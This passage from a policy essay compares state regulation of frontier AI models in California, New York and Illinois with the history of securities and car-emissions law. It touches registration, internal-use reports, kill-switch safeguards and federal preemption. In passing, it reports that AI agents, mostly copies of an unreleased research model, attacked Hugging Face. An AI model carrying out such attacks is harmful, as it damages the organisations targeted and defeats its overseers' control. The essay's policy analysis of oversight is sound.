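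This argument is weaker for a large state, which could threaten to refuse registration. California has about 12 percent of the country's people, and a developer might fix a model rather than lose those customers, whereas Apple could skip Massachusetts and still sell all its shares.

A state could also demand a safeguard instead of refusing to register a model. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul said New York could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch". A developer would probably build one shutdown system for all its users, so New Yorkers would get some protection from a model that someone in Ohio was using. A shutdown system wouldn't work for a model whose weights are already public.

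The comparison holds up better for harms that stay with the user, such as a chatbot's bad financial advice. But the frontier-model laws are about catastrophes, which cross state lines. The 49-state problem is therefore a strong argument against merit review of models by individual states, but a much weaker one against filings, since an incident report to one state can lead a developer to fix a model everywhere.

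### A product that keeps changing

Shares in a Topeka bakery carry the same rights a year after they are sold, but a developer can update an AI model a week after its release or train it further for a new purpose. The developer can also use a stronger model inside the company for months before releasing it.

Internal use may be the most important difference. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released, so a state that reviewed models only on release would not have reviewed it.

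The states address the risks of internal use by requiring quarterly summaries, but the timing is loose. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes that a developer in California can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" of its own choosing if it tells the state in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to any change. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider asking New York for a less frequent schedule. Even a quarterly summary could arrive long after an attack like the Hugging Face one, which was over in days.

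Legislators also dropped a public disclosure requirement from SB 53. An earlier version would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Mutual funds are the closest thing in securities law to AI models because their investments keep changing. Congress ended state registration of funds in 1996. Reviewing every version of a model would be harder than reviewing a fund. If a review took 60 days, the developer might replace the version before the review ended.

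*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The securities record also supports this. A developer can stay registered for years, as a stockbroker does, and report regularly on whatever models it is running. A requirement to apply separately for each release is much less likely to last.

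### Who can judge a model?

An official could review the bakery's offering by hand, using the state's formulas. But finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, and some of what they need to know is secret.

New York's AI office announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, seven weeks before it opened its registration portal. Spangler reports that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company, will be the office's deputy director. In mid-November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and named its leader, but she was still hiring the rest of the staff. The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

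The national evaluators had a long head start. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employs technical researchers and examines models for national security risks, but Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in September 2025 that the US government was still far from matching the British institute.

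The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises commercial nuclear plants closely, keeping two inspectors on site at each one. If New York did the same at eight AI developers, it would need 16 inspectors. At a hypothetical $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4 million a year, or $500,000 per developer. The state could probably recover that from the developers, because the RAISE Act charges them for the office's costs.

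So New York can find the money more easily than the specialists. AI companies want them too and can usually pay them more, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal agencies will attract them far more easily than states will. But state offices can grow. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told New York legislators that the Department of Financial Services had tripled its virtual-currency staff while she ran that work.

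States can also use outside experts, as Joseph Dolley did when he sent the fake battery to a college's engineers. New York could do the same with the AI research centre at SUNY Binghamton, which has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois will rely on private auditors to check developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), which is easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

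A small office can notice a missing report or a statement that contradicts an earlier one, and refer the matter to the attorney general. But I doubt that any of the three states could yet find a danger that the developer had missed. This gap in expertise is a reason to prefer notice filings and antifraud authority, as is the 49-state problem.

### National security

The federal government's concerns about AI include weapons, cyberattacks and competition with China, as well as the protection of investors and the economy that motivated its interest in securities. A White House official told Newsday in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

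Federal export controls can cover the same models as state AI laws. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some unpublished models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. If Washington adopts a similar rule, federal officials will need to know which companies have such models, and they may not want a state to publish the details.

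The federal interest could displace a state filing even if Congress does nothing. In 1999 California required insurers to disclose the policies that they and their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that families of Holocaust victims could make claims. The state planned to put the information in a public registry. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on settling those claims.

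A published account of how a model helped with a weapon could interfere with foreign policy, while a list of AI companies and their owners is very unlikely to. The state laws already avoid some of this conflict. They allow redactions for national security, and New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

This difference makes federal control of testing and release more likely than it would seem from the securities record alone. But it gives the federal government little reason to object to states keeping registers or punishing false statements.

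### Would car emissions be a better guide?

California set the first American limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, the industry asked for national ones. Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 and, after a long fight, overrode the states' rules in 1967, letting only California seek waivers to keep its own.

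| | Securities | Car emissions | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Thousands | A few large carmakers | Perhaps six to ten |
| Where the harm falls | On buyers in the state | Largely where people drive | Anywhere |
| From first comprehensive state law to federal override | 85 years | Less than ten years | No override yet |
| What the states kept | Fraud cases, notice filings, many small offerings | California's right to seek waivers | Undecided |

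The car industry looks more like AI than the securities industry does, both in size and in how fast events have moved. Illinois copied the California and New York laws within months of New York's final version, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty 2026) describes this as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Carmakers turned to Congress at a similar point, so the emissions precedent suggests that Congress will override state AI laws within a few years.

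It also suggests that one state could keep unusual powers, but AI would have to meet several conditions to follow that path.

**Developers would have little reason to go to Congress unless a state went well beyond disclosure.** The existing state laws are too alike to worry them. California's November report proposed emergency shutdowns and a cap on self-improving AI. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that companies use. If both states passed such laws with different limits, developers would have the same reason to go to Congress that carmakers had.

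**Companies have to be able to meet two standards.** Carmakers could build one version for California and another for the other 49 states. In a commentary for R Street, a free-market think tank, Frazier and Adam Thierer extend the commerce argument against state training rules by saying that even the richest developers can't afford to train a model to two standards. A waiver for training rules would therefore let California set them for everyone, but a waiver for audits or reporting deadlines would not. A developer could also add a filter for users in one state without changing the underlying model.

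Congress would need a reason to exempt one state from a federal AI law. It let California set its own vehicle emission limits because Los Angeles had unusually bad smog and the state already had limits of its own. The EPA can refuse California a waiver if the state no longer needs separate rules to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". California is no more exposed to a cyberattack by an AI agent than Ohio is. But it could argue that most of the developers have their head offices there and that its law took effect first. New York and Illinois would want the same treatment, and an exemption for three states would be hard to distinguish from a federal minimum that any state could exceed.

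A waiver depends on Congress wanting a compromise. It has no role in a bill that leaves all stronger state laws standing or in one that overrides every state. It becomes useful if the industry can get an override through Congress only with votes from California, whose members are sponsoring several of the federal bills.

Of these conditions, having a local reason seems to me the hardest to meet. Even if California won an exemption, later federal governments could try to cancel it. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of the state's vehicle-emission waivers, and California sued the same day.
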